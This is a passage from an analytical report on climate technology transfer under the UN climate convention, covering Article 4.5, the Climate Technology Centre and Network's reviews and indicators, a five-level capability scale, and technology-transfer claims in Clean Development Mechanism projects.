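# Climate technology transfer and the sharing of advanced AI: what the record shows

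## What the climate treaties promised and how delivery can be judged

Technology transfer is the movement of equipment, designs, skills and know-how from those who have them to those who do not, through trade, investment, licensing or aid. Know-how here means practical knowledge that is not in any patent or manual and that people learn from one another and by doing. Transfer has been part of climate law since 1992, when governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which nearly every country still negotiates on climate. Rich countries had produced the largest share of greenhouse gases, and poorer countries joined the treaty on the understanding that they would receive money and technology. Governments have since set up a policy committee, an advice service, funds and a carbon market to deliver this support, but they still disagree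 about what was promised.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has proposed an AI hub modeled on one of these institutions, the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN). Anyone deciding whether to copy the CTCN needs to know what lasting effects it had in the countries it served.

### What Article 4.5 obliges rich countries to do

Under Article 4, paragraph 5 of the convention, developed countries "shall take all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate" the transfer of, or access to, environmentally sound technologies and know-how, particularly for developing countries. They must also support the growth of developing countries' own capacities and technologies. The paragraph specifies no sum of money, deadline or list of technologies.

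An earlier negotiating draft, now in the United Nations digital library, placed the duty on "All Parties, particularly" the developed ones, and covered access to technology *and* its transfer. The adopted text places the duty on developed countries alone, but it joins access and transfer with "or". A government that has helped put a technology on sale abroad can therefore say it has taken a step under the article, even if no buyer learned how the technology works.

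Poorer countries emphasize the words "shall" and "all". According to *After Belém* (Prempeh, 2026), an analysis of what the latest reforms offer Africa, they have consistently read the article as a substantive obligation. Paragraph 7 of the same article supports their case, since it ties how far poorer countries carry out their own commitments to how far rich countries deliver money and technology. At the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, made the parallel argument about finance, calling it a "legal obligation" that continues from the 1992 convention (Raman, 2026, *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*).

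Rich countries rely on the words "practicable" and "as appropriate", and they do face a real difficulty, because their governments do not own most of the technology. Perrone (2022), in *Technology Transfer and Climate Change*, a brief for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, stresses that the convention binds states, not companies. Governments that export technology, and most international business associations, therefore favour voluntary deals on terms that buyer and seller agree. On this view, a rich country's role is to subsidise, insure and advise, and the recipient's is to create an "enabling environment" with predictable regulation, patent protection and lower risk for investors. Prempeh notes that many poorer countries regard that phrase as a disguised precondition, because it shifts the work to them while donors still decide how much help to give and on what terms.

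Part of the dispute is over what "transfer" means. Perrone traces two ideas of it that are much older than the convention. Multinational firms have tended to think of transfer as a kind of export, which ends once the seller has installed the equipment and passed on the know-how to run it, perhaps with a maintenance contract. Developing countries have meant absorbing the knowledge and being able to adapt it to local conditions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body, took the wider view in 2000, defining transfer to include "the process of learning to understand, utilize and replicate the technology". Someone who holds the export view can therefore find thirty years of compliance in the trade statistics, while someone who holds the wider view can find very little transfer in the same shipments.

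The word "shall" makes Article 4.5 a duty, so poorer countries are right that the help is not charity. But the duty is only to make an effort, by taking practicable steps, and the article gives no way to calculate how far a country has fallen short. The argument has therefore moved to the budgets of particular institutions. UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), a draft decision from June, has two rival paragraphs on who should pay for the centre that runs the CTCN. One invites contributions from "Parties in a position to do so", and the other invites "developed country Parties" to provide "adequate, predictable and sustained" money.

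### The institutions

For most of its first two decades, Article 4.5 had few institutions to carry it out. Governments created an expert group on technology transfer in 2001, but developing countries disliked its top-down planning, and for years most of the effort went into gathering information about which technologies existed. At Copenhagen in 2009, poorer countries asked for looser patent rules on climate technology, but rich countries and business associations refused.

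A year later, at Cancún, governments agreed on institutions instead. Decision 1/CP.16 created the Technology Mechanism, with the Technology Executive Committee as its policy arm and the CTCN as its implementation arm. Neither can require a company to license anything or a government to pay for anything.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept this arrangement. In Article 10, governments share a long-term vision of "fully realizing" technology development and transfer, agree to strengthen their cooperation, and make the Technology Mechanism serve the new agreement as well as the old one. The article also promises developing countries financial support, without specifying who will provide it. According to Perrone, poorer countries wanted specific commitments linked to the cost of patents and other intellectual property during the negotiations, but rich countries resisted any reference to the subject.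 The compromise was a "technology framework" to guide the two existing bodies.

| Body | What it does | What a country can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Executive Committee | Studies policy and makes recommendations to governments | Reports and guidance |
| CTCN | Answers requests that arrive through a designated office in each country's government | Technical assistance: a plan, feasibility study, draft regulation, training course or small pilot |
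| Global Environment Facility | Finances projects under several environmental treaties, including a technology transfer programme dating from 2008 | Mostly grants |
| Green Climate Fund | Finances projects through approved intermediary organisations; the largest fund dedicated to the convention | Grants, loans, equity and guarantees |
| Clean Development Mechanism | Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, gave emission-cutting projects credits that rich countries could buy | Income from the credits, sometimes with foreign equipment |

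The two technology bodies and the two funds answer to the same annual conference, but UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026) for Antalya lists the technology bodies' joint report under one item and the funds' reports under another. This separation has practical consequences. According to Prempeh, successive conferences have acknowledged that the technology and finance sides are poorly linked and that countries struggle to turn their technology plans into funded projects.

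At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, governments adopted a Technology Implementation Programme with yearly dialogues and a review in 2034, but no fund of its own. They also extended the centre's term to 2041. The next conference, in Antalya, failed to agree on its overall political text but adopted seven decisions on technology, the most important of which settled who will host the centre (Chatterjee and Kung, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026). The June draft had named the UN Environment Programme as host.

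### Five levels of capability

Capability is what a country's people and firms can do with a technology without outside help. It has five levels: use, operate and repair, adapt, produce, and invent. To see how far apart these levels are, suppose a sunny country gets its first solar plant, with a capacity of 50 megawatts. A development bank lends the money. A foreign contractor ships in the panels and the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current a grid carries. A year later the plant is running.

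On opening day the country has reached the first level, *use*. Its grid company buys the power. Local labourers dug the cable trenches and now wash the panels, while the contractor's engineers monitor the output from abroad under a long service contract.

If a batch of inverters fails in the third year and the plant stands idle until a foreign crew arrives with foreign parts, the country is still at the first level, even if its staff hold training certificates. It reaches the second level, *operate and repair*, when its own technicians can find the fault, have the spare parts and software passwords to fix it, and can keep output near the design figure after the service contract ends.

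*Adapting* the technology requires more. Dust cuts the output every dry season, and the plant trips whenever the weak local grid becomes unstable. Engineers who can adapt the technology will change the cleaning schedule and the inverter settings, and will design the second plant differently, with different row spacing or with batteries for the evening peak. To do this, they need to know why the first plant was designed as it was, which the contractor may never have had a reason to tell them.

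At the fourth level, *produce*, local firms make the steel frames, then cables and transformers, and perhaps eventually the panels. A claim that a country has reached a level has to name the technology too. For example, if a foreign supplier installs a ready-to-run panel factory that assembles imported cells on imported machines, the country is at "produce" for panels but at "use" for panel-making machinery. At the fifth level, *invent*, a local laboratory or firm develops something new that people elsewhere want, such as a coating that sheds dust.

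Countries may not reach the five levels in order. A country with a steel industry may make frames for solar panels long before anyone there can repair an inverter. Not every country needs all five levels in every technology, and a small island state may sensibly stop at repair. But stopping at the first level is hard to reconcile with the second sentence of Article 4.5, which concerns poorer countries' own capacities.

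The usual statistics do not measure any of this. If the plant produces on average a fifth of its maximum output, it yields about 88 gigawatt-hours a year and avoids the same emissions whether the technician flew in or lives nearby. A fund can report megawatts and tonnes of carbon dioxide accurately without showing whether anyone learned anything.

Perrone cites a 2018 study by Kirchherr and Urban that judged transfer projects by whether the recipients could operate, maintain, replicate and innovate on what they received. About a third succeeded. In another third, the recipients could operate the technology but not replicate it, and the rest failed. Because the study drew on published research, it covers only projects that scholars chose to write about, so its results are not a success rate for climate aid as a whole. They do suggest that recipients often can operate a technology but not replicate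 it.

### Outputs, outcomes and the missing comparison

Evaluators distinguish an institution's *outputs*, such as reports, workshops and feasibility studies, from its *outcomes*. Outcomes are what others do as a result, such as a ministry passing a grid-connection rule or an investor signing a loan. Capability is a further step, and it may not follow even when there are both outputs and outcomes. The imaginary solar plant, for example, had a feasibility study and a loan, but when it opened no one in the country could repair it.

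Prempeh finds that the UN still tracks technology transfer mainly by activity, such as workshops held and requests processed, with some qualitative feedback about results. Governments also negotiate over how to measure progress. A draft of the Belém programme called for monitoring and evaluation "indicators", but the version that governments adopted refers to "methodologies" instead and gives no particular body the job of defining indicators. Prempeh proposes some indicators, including the share of projects that domestic institutions lead and the change in what poor households pay for energy. These would be an improvement, although the first would also count projects in which a domestic institution hires foreigners for all the difficult work.

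The fullest official evaluation, UNFCCC's *First periodic assessment of the effectiveness and adequacy of the support provided* (2022), shows how hard it is to judge delivery from the inside. The convention's own secretariat examined the Technology Mechanism's work from 2017 to 2021. It read the documents, interviewed 15 people, commissioned case studies of the Dominican Republic, Thailand and Tanzania, and surveyed members and observers of the policy committee, along with the CTCN's board and staff. The survey drew 22 answers, a response rate of 34 per cent, and a second survey on the draft conclusions drew 16, or 24 per cent. Most of the people asked helped run the institutions or attended their meetings.

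The secretariat also used surveys of the government offices that send requests to the CTCN. In 2020, 56 per cent of respondents thought that its assistance had supported or influenced activities that could reduce emissions. These were opinions about potential reductions, from people whose offices receive the help for free. The CTCN's own emission figures were forecasts without a baseline, and different contractors' reports were too inconsistent to combine. Technical assistance also generally had no follow-up to check its results.

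Self-reports are still useful, particularly when they go against the respondent's interest. In the 2022 survey, 69 per cent of these offices described the spread of the policy committee's recommendations in their own countries as low, 31 per cent as moderate, and none as high. Respondents had little reason to understate the spread, so these answers are better evidence than the 56 per cent.

Judging delivery also requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the institution. This has become the hardest part for solar and wind power, because prices have fallen so far that countries now get much of the equipment without institutional support. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, reports in UNFCCC's *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) that renewables made up over 85 per cent of the power capacity added worldwide last year,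 and that more than 90 per cent of new renewable projects generate electricity more cheaply than their fossil-fuel equivalents. A solar plant supported by a fund may be one that a commercial developer would have built a year later.

Suppose a fund supports solar power in ten countries, and their combined solar capacity grows from 100 to 400 megawatts in five years. In ten similar countries without the fund, it grows from 100 to 350. The fund can plausibly claim 50 megawatts, while a before-and-after comparison would credit it with all 300. That estimate of 50 could be too high if the fund picked the countries where building was easiest, or too low if developers in the other ten copied projects in the funded countries.

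Stiell argues in his statement that without UN-convened cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, against about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their current pledges. The gap between those figures reflects everything that has happened to energy in the meantime, including the collapse in the price of solar panels, and it cannot be used to work out how much the technology institutions contributed.

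Cheap equipment also changes how to judge an institution's contribution. When panels were expensive, paying for them was a real contribution. Now that many countries can reach the first level through ordinary trade, an institution has more to prove at the levels above it. Countries that buy cheap hardware get only some of the know-how with it, though local installers do learn a good deal by installing.

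A complete claim that an institution delivered technology has to specify the technology, the level of capability people reached, how that was measured, and what would probably have happened without the institution. The best evidence compares places that received help with similar places that did not, some years after the funding ended. The next best is independent case studies in which someone visited the site and found out who does the repairs. Counts of reports and courses show only that an institution was active, and favourable opinions from people who run it or benefit from it show little beyond goodwill. Few evaluations of the climate institutions cover all four parts of such a claim, and those that leave something out support narrower conclusions.

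## Technical assistance on request: the Climate Technology Centre and Network

The Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) is the part of the Technology Mechanism that countries can ask for help. It consists of a small centre, hosted by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and a network of more than 900 organisations that do most of the work. About half of these organisations are private firms. The CTCN pays experts to work on a problem that a developing country's government has picked. It does not lend money or ship equipment, so its results depend heavily on what the country can do with advice.

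### One request, from idea to follow-up

In the imaginary country from the previous section, the solar plant stands idle whenever an inverter fails. The energy ministry wants local technicians who can repair inverters, and an official suggests asking the CTCN for help.

The ministry cannot apply directly. Every request must go through the national designated entity, an office that each government names for this purpose, often inside its environment ministry. By 2021, 133 of the 154 developing countries in the convention had named one, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the second independent review of the effective implementation* (2021). In a survey for UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026), which covers 2021 to 2025, officials from these offices overwhelmingly reported that they lacked the money and materials to do the job. Most of those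 who described their workload heard from potential applicants only once or twice a year. Of the 242 emails the reviewers sent to national offices, 55 bounced. With nearly a quarter of the UN's listed addresses dead, some requests probably stop at this stage and are never recorded.

If the office answers and is keen, it has to show on the request form that the idea fits the country's national plans and its climate pledge under the Paris Agreement. The Centre then screens the request. Since 2024 it has used tighter criteria that reflect the five themes of its work programme, which include energy systems and sustainable mobility. Inverter repair fits easily under energy systems. A country with a need outside the themes has a harder time, and some respondents complained that the Centre now sets priorities from the top down.

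If the request passes, the Centre prepares a *response plan*, which defines the problem, the tasks and the budget. It turns the plan into terms of reference and invites Network members to bid. In principle, the Centre can call on specialists in almost any climate technology without employing them, but many members never bid, and those who do are unevenly spread across regions.

By now the ministry may have been waiting a long time. In 2025 the CTCN had 17 requests under review, 54 in design and 62 in delivery, and it completed 29 projects. If those are year-end counts, clearing the 133 unfinished requests at that pace would take more than four years, although some will lapse. The reviewers found that planning, bidding and delivery had all taken longer than the CTCN's own benchmarks. They blamed staff shortages, changes of leadership and slow procurement, including UNEP's complex procedures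 for choosing consultants. In some cases the country no longer needed the help when it came. In a 2024 survey of national offices, a majority considered the assistance timely, but the comparison with benchmarks is better evidence of delay because it uses recorded times rather than officials' impressions.

Eventually a foreign engineering consultancy wins the tender and sends a team. The ministry gets a training curriculum, a draft standard for service contracts and perhaps a short course for twenty technicians. Eight national officials described problems with delivery, including slow procurement, poor communication with partners abroad and substandard work by subcontractors. Elsewhere in the survey, some respondents who gave low ratings complained that experts had worked remotely when the job needed fieldwork.

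The ministry then needs money for test benches, spare parts and instructors' salaries, without which a curriculum is of little use. The CTCN does not provide this money, so the ministry has to take its plan to the Green Climate Fund or the Global Environment Facility (GEF). Each fund deals with its own contact office in the country, and the reviewers found that these offices and the CTCN's cooperate too little. The funds also work to different timetables, and their priorities change, so a plan that met a fund's criteria when the experts started may no longer do so when they finish. The reviewers identified a few successes, such as a proposal from Kenya Commercial Bank that the Green Climate Fund's project preparation facility took up, but concluded that the CTCN's work with the two funds had led to few larger projects.

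The imaginary country would probably get a good plan for reaching the second level of capability, *operate and repair*, but stay at the first.

### What the third review measured

The consultancy Ernst & Young conducted the third review, from September 2025 to August 2026. It read documents, interviewed 22 people and ran three online surveys, but its methods did not include project visits. Only four of the interviewees came from national offices in developing countries, and the reviewers chose them from survey respondents who had offered to talk further. The other 18 worked for, oversaw, funded or cooperated with the CTCN. Completed surveys came from 57 national officials (a 30 per cent response rate), 186 Network members (14 per cent) and 22 local organisations that had received assistance (25 per cent). These rates exclude addresses that bounced.

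Some of the results rest on far fewer answers. According to the main text, 63 per cent of national offices took a positive view of assistance that covers several countries at once, but that was five of the eight officials who answered the question. The other three are the "38 per cent" who, a few paragraphs later, did not find it more effective than help for a single country. Countries' actions are more informative here. Only two of the 147 projects that the CTCN completed in the five years were multi-country, and countries submitted only two requests for such projects between 2021 and 2024. One respondent explained that these projects move at the speed of the slowest participant.

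National officials and beneficiaries both gave technical assistance an average satisfaction score of 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. The officials' average comes from at most 33 people. People with no interest in the CTCN presumably did not answer the emailed survey. The score is decent evidence that most users who stay in touch with the CTCN like dealing with it, but they were not asked whether anyone in their country could now do something new.

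The CTCN's own indicators look much stronger.

| Indicator | Yearly target | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, strategies, plans, laws, agreements and regulations that assistance helped to develop | 10 | 68 |
| People attending training | 1,000–1,500 | 3,067 |
| Countries with a stronger national system of innovation | 4–5 | 15 |
| Events on research, demonstration and innovation | 5 | 23 |
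| Events with climate funds and other financial institutions | 3–5 | 11 |
| Technical assistance projects | 30 | 29 completed |
| Partnerships | 5–10 | 5 |

The widest margins are mostly for things the CTCN can produce itself, such as documents, courses and events. It only just reached the bottom of its range for partnerships, which need someone else's agreement.

The CTCN's most impressive figure, the 68 policies and plans, is hard to interpret. The target of 10 was very low, since the CTCN had reported 33 such documents in 2021 and 34 in 2022, and the number never fell below 21, even after the definitions changed in 2023. The total then more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, while completed projects rose only from 24 to 29. Perhaps each project now produces more documents, or perhaps the CTCN counts them differently. A law and a draft strategy each count as one document, and the total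 does not show how many governments adopted what the experts had written. Some did, since many national offices reported in the 2024 survey that recommendations had been included in policies or project pipelines.

Other figures in the review conflict. The reviewers conclude that the CTCN has shifted towards adaptation, or coping with climate change rather than cutting emissions. They base this on a rise in the share of adaptation-only requests from 29 per cent in 2021 to 42.5 per cent in 2025, but a table in their annex shows this share falling from 49 per cent to 31 per cent. Until somebody reconciles the two sets of figures, it is hard to know which kind of technology most of the assistance concerned.

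None of the indicators can place a country on the five-level scale. Some documents help a country reach the first level. For instance, a clear rule for connecting solar plants to the grid may attract developers who would otherwise have built elsewhere. Training could lift people to the second level, but the CTCN counted only attendance. The review offers evidence that some governments have become better at choosing technologies and planning for them, a more modest gain that comes before the first level. That evidence comes largely from interviews and the CTCN's own reports.

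The CTCN also tries to connect countries with suppliers and investors. It counted 23 "matchmaking opportunities" at a 2024 industry fair in South Korea, but the reviewers found that such contacts typically ended before anyone discussed finance or construction. Network members still scored the CTCN's progress in this role at 3.2 out of 4, though only 29 per cent of those who answered had formed a partnership with a national office since joining.

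### Criticisms that keep coming back

Ernst & Young's French firm had also conducted the second review, which made seven recommendations in 2021. Six have counterparts among the third review's nine: raise more money, evaluate projects after they close, improve communication with the host, make better use of the Network, strengthen the national offices, and improve its matchmaking. The CTCN carried out the seventh, which was to consult countries before writing the next work programme.

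After the first review, in 2017, the CTCN refined its monitoring to capture long-term effects. Four years later, the second review still recommended regular evaluation of projects after they had closed. In 2022 the convention's own secretariat also asked for follow-up in its assessment of the Technology Mechanism. The CTCN presented a follow-up form to its advisory board in April 2024, tested it in 2025 and scheduled the roll-out for 2026. The policy committee and the CTCN have been discussing a common monitoring system since 2019 but have not finished it. The third review, published in August 2026, included follow-up evaluation in its first recommendation.

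The same group of consultants wrote two of these reviews, and the 2026 survey reuses much of the earlier one's structure. This makes them easier to compare, but they confirm each other less strongly than reports from two different firms would. There is some independent support. A 2022 evaluation for UNEP and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which then ran the CTCN together, found that the CTCN had not developed consistent links with related programmes. It recommended reaching more people in each country, including through UNIDO's field offices. In 2023 UNEP took over full management. According to UNFCCC's third review, the change made it clearer who was in charge, but it also led the CTCN to lose some of its technical specialists and disrupted its presence in Latin America and Asia. A 2024 UNEP evaluation is among the sources for the finding that Network members take part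 unevenly and that follow-up is too weak.

A shortage of money explains a good part of this record. The reviewers raised it in almost every chapter, and the CTCN reported insufficient funding every year. But more money alone would not have shortened UNEP's procurement rules or put the national offices in touch with finance ministries. Four regional technology centres, which development banks host with GEF support, do have direct contact with ministries of finance and energy. In 2021 UNFCCC's second review described their expertise as a natural complement to the CTCN's. At the time, the centres and the CTCN did little more together than exchange information, and five years later the third review still found their cooperation limited.

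The second review is also the best source on what would have happened without the CTCN. Its respondents suggested that other funders could have paid for the same projects, but that the CTCN's help got them started and carried out sooner. This was their opinion, and nobody compared assisted projects with similar ones elsewhere. If they are right, the CTCN's main contribution in many cases was to speed projects up. Delay is therefore a more serious fault for the CTCN than for an institution whose projects would never have happened otherwise, because a request that waits in the queue for two years may lose the whole advantage.

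The second review also noted as an exception that the CTCN supports early-stage projects that may be too small for development banks. Those projects may otherwise have received no support, so the CTCN's contribution to them could be larger than the general answer suggests.

### The adaptation accelerator

The CTCN's most convincing work is in the Climate Innovation Accelerator, which the Adaptation Fund set up with the CTCN and the UN Development Programme as partners. The Adaptation Fund is a smaller climate fund that pays for projects such as flood protection and drought-resistant farming. Between 2020 and 2025, the accelerator supported 25 pilot projects in 23 countries. According to the UNFCCC, it also helped innovators get USD 17 million from the Adaptation Fund to scale up.

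This differs from ordinary technical assistance in two ways that probably matter. First, a pilot has to work at a real site, so people there learn at least to use the technology and may find out why it breaks. Second, the next funder was part of the programme from the beginning, so an innovator with a promising pilot did not have to start again with a different institution, through a different national office, under criteria that nobody had considered when the pilot began.

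Evidence beyond the level of use is still thin. The USD 17 million is money that people can now spend, but it does not show how many of the pilots kept running or who maintains them. It also partly reflects the Adaptation Fund's own generosity, since the fund paid for the accelerator and then supplied the larger grants. Some of the innovators might have won those grants anyway, because innovation programmes tend to attract capable applicants. A comparison with similar applicants the accelerator rejected would show how much its help added. Even so, this is the clearest case in the review of advice regularly leading to funding, and designers of similar services would do well to copy the built-in second step.

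### Technology needs assessments and their action plans

Long before a country sends a request to the CTCN, it may have gone through a technology needs assessment. The government picks the sectors that matter most, such as farming or power, and ranks the technologies that could help in each. Officials and local experts then identify the barriers to the highest-ranked technologies, such as import duty, a missing standard or a lack of trained people. The resulting technology action plan lists what should happen, who should do it and what it would cost.

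The method is sensible and puts local people in charge of the choice. It also teaches a skill, because people learn more about irrigation by comparing ten systems than by reading a supplier's brochure. But the output is again a plan, and its value depends on someone paying to carry it out.

The Green Climate Fund's readiness programme, which gives countries money to prepare for larger projects, paid for some of these assessments. With its support, countries completed 11 in 2022, all with action plans, then four in 2023 and one each in 2024 and 2025. The reviewers attribute the fall to a change in UNEP's programming and to a new fund rule that requires a country to submit a readiness strategy before it can get readiness money.

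It is harder to find out what became of the finished plans. UNFCCC's third review names GEF-funded projects in Tanzania and Uganda that built on priorities from their assessments. National officials also reported using the assessments, along with climate pledges and adaptation plans, to decide what to request from the CTCN. The CTCN takes up some of this work, and one official valued its help in carrying out an action plan, but others felt it should give more weight to the technologies in the assessments. Nobody appears to have followed a large sample of action plans to see how many of the listed projects exist, so the few known successes could be typical or could be the only ones. A country can complete an assessment, send a request based on it, receive a feasibility study, and still have only documents after several years of work.

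### The case for the defence

The CTCN's defenders argue that much of this criticism judges an advice service as if it were a development bank. The reviewers themselves describe its contribution as "upstream", meaning the planning and rule-making that come before anyone builds anything. This work is necessary, but commercial lenders rarely pay for it, and its results are hard to trace because many other people are involved between the advice and the finished power plant.

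The budget supports this argument. From 2021 to 2025 the CTCN received about USD 50 million, some of it earmarked, to serve every developing country in the convention. Even if it had spent all of that on the 147 completed projects, leaving nothing for staff, training or forums, the average would have been about USD 340,000 per project. The hypothetical 50-megawatt solar plant would cost several times the CTCN's yearly income. Governments keep adding tasks without adding money, and several interviewees complained about this. Ernst & Young concluded that the CTCN gave strong value for money, although the third review, unlike the second, did not compare it with similar organisations.

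The defence is a good answer to anyone who expected the CTCN to bring whole industries to poorer countries, but it is weaker on two other points. First, governments gave the CTCN a mandate that goes beyond planning and includes helping countries to operate, maintain and adapt technology, so it ought to know whether any of its trainees can do so. Second, a small budget does not excuse the lack of follow-up, because asking the national office two years later whether the ministry adopted the draft rule, or whether the pilot still runs, costs far less than the project did. The CTCN attributes the gap to staff turnover as well as money, and upstream effects are hard to measure precisely. But the CTCN has no simple record of what happened after each of the 147 projects, which would have been the best evidence for the defence.

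Some users dispute this defence. When asked what had held back results in their countries, a few national officials said that the assistance was too soft and that they would have preferred demonstration projects. One saw the CTCN as more managerial than technical. Only a handful of people gave these optional answers, but the answers went against their own interest.

### New functions, the same host

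Governments responded to some of these criticisms at the 2025 conference in Belém. They extended the Centre's term to 2041 and revised its functions, which UNFCCC's June 2026 conclusions on the host reproduce. At a country's request, the Centre is to support pilot and demonstration projects as well as plans, and to help prepare proposals that a fund could finance. Its matchmaking is now explicitly meant to secure funding for technologies that countries have identified as needed. It must also give the national offices technical and logistical support and work with them to evaluate the long-term impact of its assistance. The new text addresses nearly every recurring criticism, but it does not specify how much money the Centre will have for this work.

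The Technology Implementation Programme, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026) lists among Belém's achievements, has the same weakness. It focuses on the stage where CTCN projects tend to stall, when a country knows which technology it wants and has to get it built. Its yearly dialogues could help if the people who run the funds attend them and change their criteria as a result. At Bonn in June 2026, governments agreed to bring the funds into future technology workplans and to encourage closer cooperation inside each country, according to a summary by Ipieca (2026), an oil and gas industry association. They also launched a second periodic assessment of the Technology Mechanism, which will examine whether support for the Mechanism has been sufficient and effective.

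In 2026, organisations competed again to run the Centre. UNEP had won the first contest in 2012, when a panel ranked its consortium above the GEF and Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian certification company (IISD 2012). In January 2026 the convention's secretariat issued a new call and received 22 proposals, only six of which contained all the mandatory information. Six members of the CTCN's advisory board and four members of the policy committee judged them, according to a footnote in UNFCCC's draft decision. The panel's report, UNFCCC's *Evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), was published on 28 May and shortlisted UNEP and a joint bid by UNIDO and the UN Office for Project Services, which manages procurement and projects for the rest of the UN.

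The rival bid appeared to address the CTCN's weak points. UNIDO had the technical staff and field offices that the Centre lost in 2023, and procurement is the Project Services office's main business. But another change of host would have risked a second disruption like the one after UNIDO left, and the current hosting arrangement was close to expiring. By 15 June delegates in Bonn seemed to have converged, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 15 June 2026* (2026). Three days later they recommended UNEP as host and encouraged it to work with both members of the losing bid. Earth Negotiations Bulletin called the agreement a bright spot in a difficult meeting because it would keep technological support going in 2027. The November conference in Antalya finalized the decision.

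Unfortunately, the third review, which named the host's procedures as a cause of delay, appeared on 20 August, two months after governments had in effect chosen the host. Governments could still use it in Antalya to shape the agreement with UNEP. The outline of that agreement already covered staffing, fundraising and partnerships. If the agreement also set time limits for procurement and required UNEP to publish what became of each project two or three years after it closed, it would address the two criticisms that matter most to a country waiting for an answer.

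## Carbon credits as a channel: the Clean Development Mechanism

The CTCN produces plans, and countries then have to find funding to build them. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) instead rewarded projects that companies wanted to build and let them choose the technology. Governments created it in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits only for rich countries. A rich country could meet part of its limit by buying credits from projects in poorer countries, where cutting a tonne of emissions usually cost less. UNFCCC (2025) counted 7,830 registered projects and more than 2.4 billion credits by November 2025.

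The CDM's formal purposes were cheaper emission cuts and "sustainable development" in the host country. UNFCCC's *The Contribution of the Clean Development Mechanism under the Kyoto Protocol* (2010) acknowledges that the CDM had no explicit mandate for technology transfer. Any transfer was a side effect of the search for cheap emission cuts. Developers had to describe their technology, but they did not have to report whether any of it came from abroad.

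### How a project earned credits

Suppose the developer of the imaginary 50-megawatt solar plant applies. It first estimates a *baseline*, the emissions that would occur without the plant. If the country's existing power stations emit 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 70,000 tonnes to generate the 88 gigawatt-hours the plant produces each year. The plant emits almost nothing, so it can earn about 70,000 credits a year, one for each tonne below the baseline.

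The developer must also show that the project is *additional*, meaning it would not have gone ahead without the income from credits. It might argue that the plant would otherwise earn too little, or that some obstacle stands in the way, such as a technology nobody in the country has used. The developer has to make this case before there is anything to measure.

All of this goes into a *project design document*. The host government approves the project, and an auditor paid by the developer checks the document and invites public comments. The CDM's Executive Board then registers the project. Once the plant is running, the developer measures its output, an auditor verifies the figures, and the board issues the credits. A foreign power company or government buys them and counts them towards its own emissions limit.

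The additionality test matters because each credit lets the buyer emit one more tonne. If the solar plant would have gone ahead without the credits, selling them raises global emissions. In that case, the scheme also did not cause the transfer of any technology that came with the plant.

### What the project documents claimed

Because the design documents were public, researchers could search thousands of them for claims of technology transfer. Haites, Duan and Seres (2006), in *Technology transfer by CDM projects*, found such claims in roughly one-third of projects, which accounted for almost two-thirds of the expected emission cuts. Seres (2008), in *Analysis of Technology Transfer in CDM Projects*, examined 3,296 registered and proposed projects for the UN secretariat and found claims in 36 per cent, which accounted for 59 per cent of the expected cuts. Two years later, the secretariat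 examined 4,984 projects in 81 countries and found claims in 30 per cent, which accounted for 48 per cent of the cuts. A later update, *Technology transfer in the CDM*, covers the 3,949 projects registered by March 2012 and puts the share of projects at 39 per cent or more.

These percentages are not fully comparable, mainly because many documents did not mention technology transfer. Seres counted these documents as cases of no transfer. In the 2010 study they made up 24 per cent of the total, and excluding them raises the share of projects claiming transfer from 30 to 40 per cent.

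The CDM's rules did not define technology transfer, so researchers relied on what developers seemed to mean by it. According to Seres, developers almost always meant that the project would use equipment or knowledge "not previously available in the host country". The coders searched for words such as "import", "foreign" and "indigenous", and recorded whether a project would bring in equipment, knowledge or both. They excluded transfers between regions of the same country, which a few Indian developers had claimed.

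Technology transfer varied greatly by project type. The table shows some of the types in the 2010 study. Its last column excludes project documents that don't mention technology transfer.

| Project type | Projects | Average expected cut (tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year) | Share claiming transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFCs (industrial gases) | 22 | 3,696,000 | 91% |
| Nitrous oxide | 70 | 711,000 | 100% |
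| Landfill gas | 297 | 155,000 | 82% |
| Hydropower | 1,372 | 110,000 | 13% |
| Wind | 923 | 92,000 | 34% |
| Biomass energy | 643 | 68,000 | 34% |
| Solar | 47 | 22,000 | 60% |

Larger projects claimed technology transfer more often, even after UNFCCC's researchers controlled for project type and country. In their model, each additional 100,000 tonnes of annual emission cuts raised the odds of a claim by about a tenth. Haites and colleagues found that large projects more often imported equipment, while small ones tended to bring in knowledge, alone or with equipment.

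Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière (2008), in *The Clean Development Mechanism and the international diffusion of technologies*, studied 644 projects and found that technology transfer was 50 per cent more likely when the project was in a subsidiary of a rich-country company. Having an official credit buyer helped less. This makes sense because a parent company can send its own engineers and designs, while a buyer of credits may never visit the site.

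The 2010 study does not clearly show that foreign participation made projects much more likely to claim technology transfer. Among "unilateral" projects, which only the host government had approved when the project document was published, 27 per cent claimed transfer, against 30 per cent of all projects. The study reports 40 per cent for all projects, but that figure leaves out projects whose documents do not mention transfer, while the 27 per cent counts them in the total. In the better of the study's two statistical models, the effect of unilateral status was not significant.

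The same problem affects the comparison between countries. The study describes Brazil's 25 per cent as well below the 40 per cent average, but its annex gives Brazil 38 per cent once the silent documents are removed. India appears to have the lowest rate, at 13 per cent against China's 19, but 40 per cent of Indian documents were silent, compared with 9 per cent of Chinese ones. Without the silent documents, both countries' rates are just over 20 per cent.

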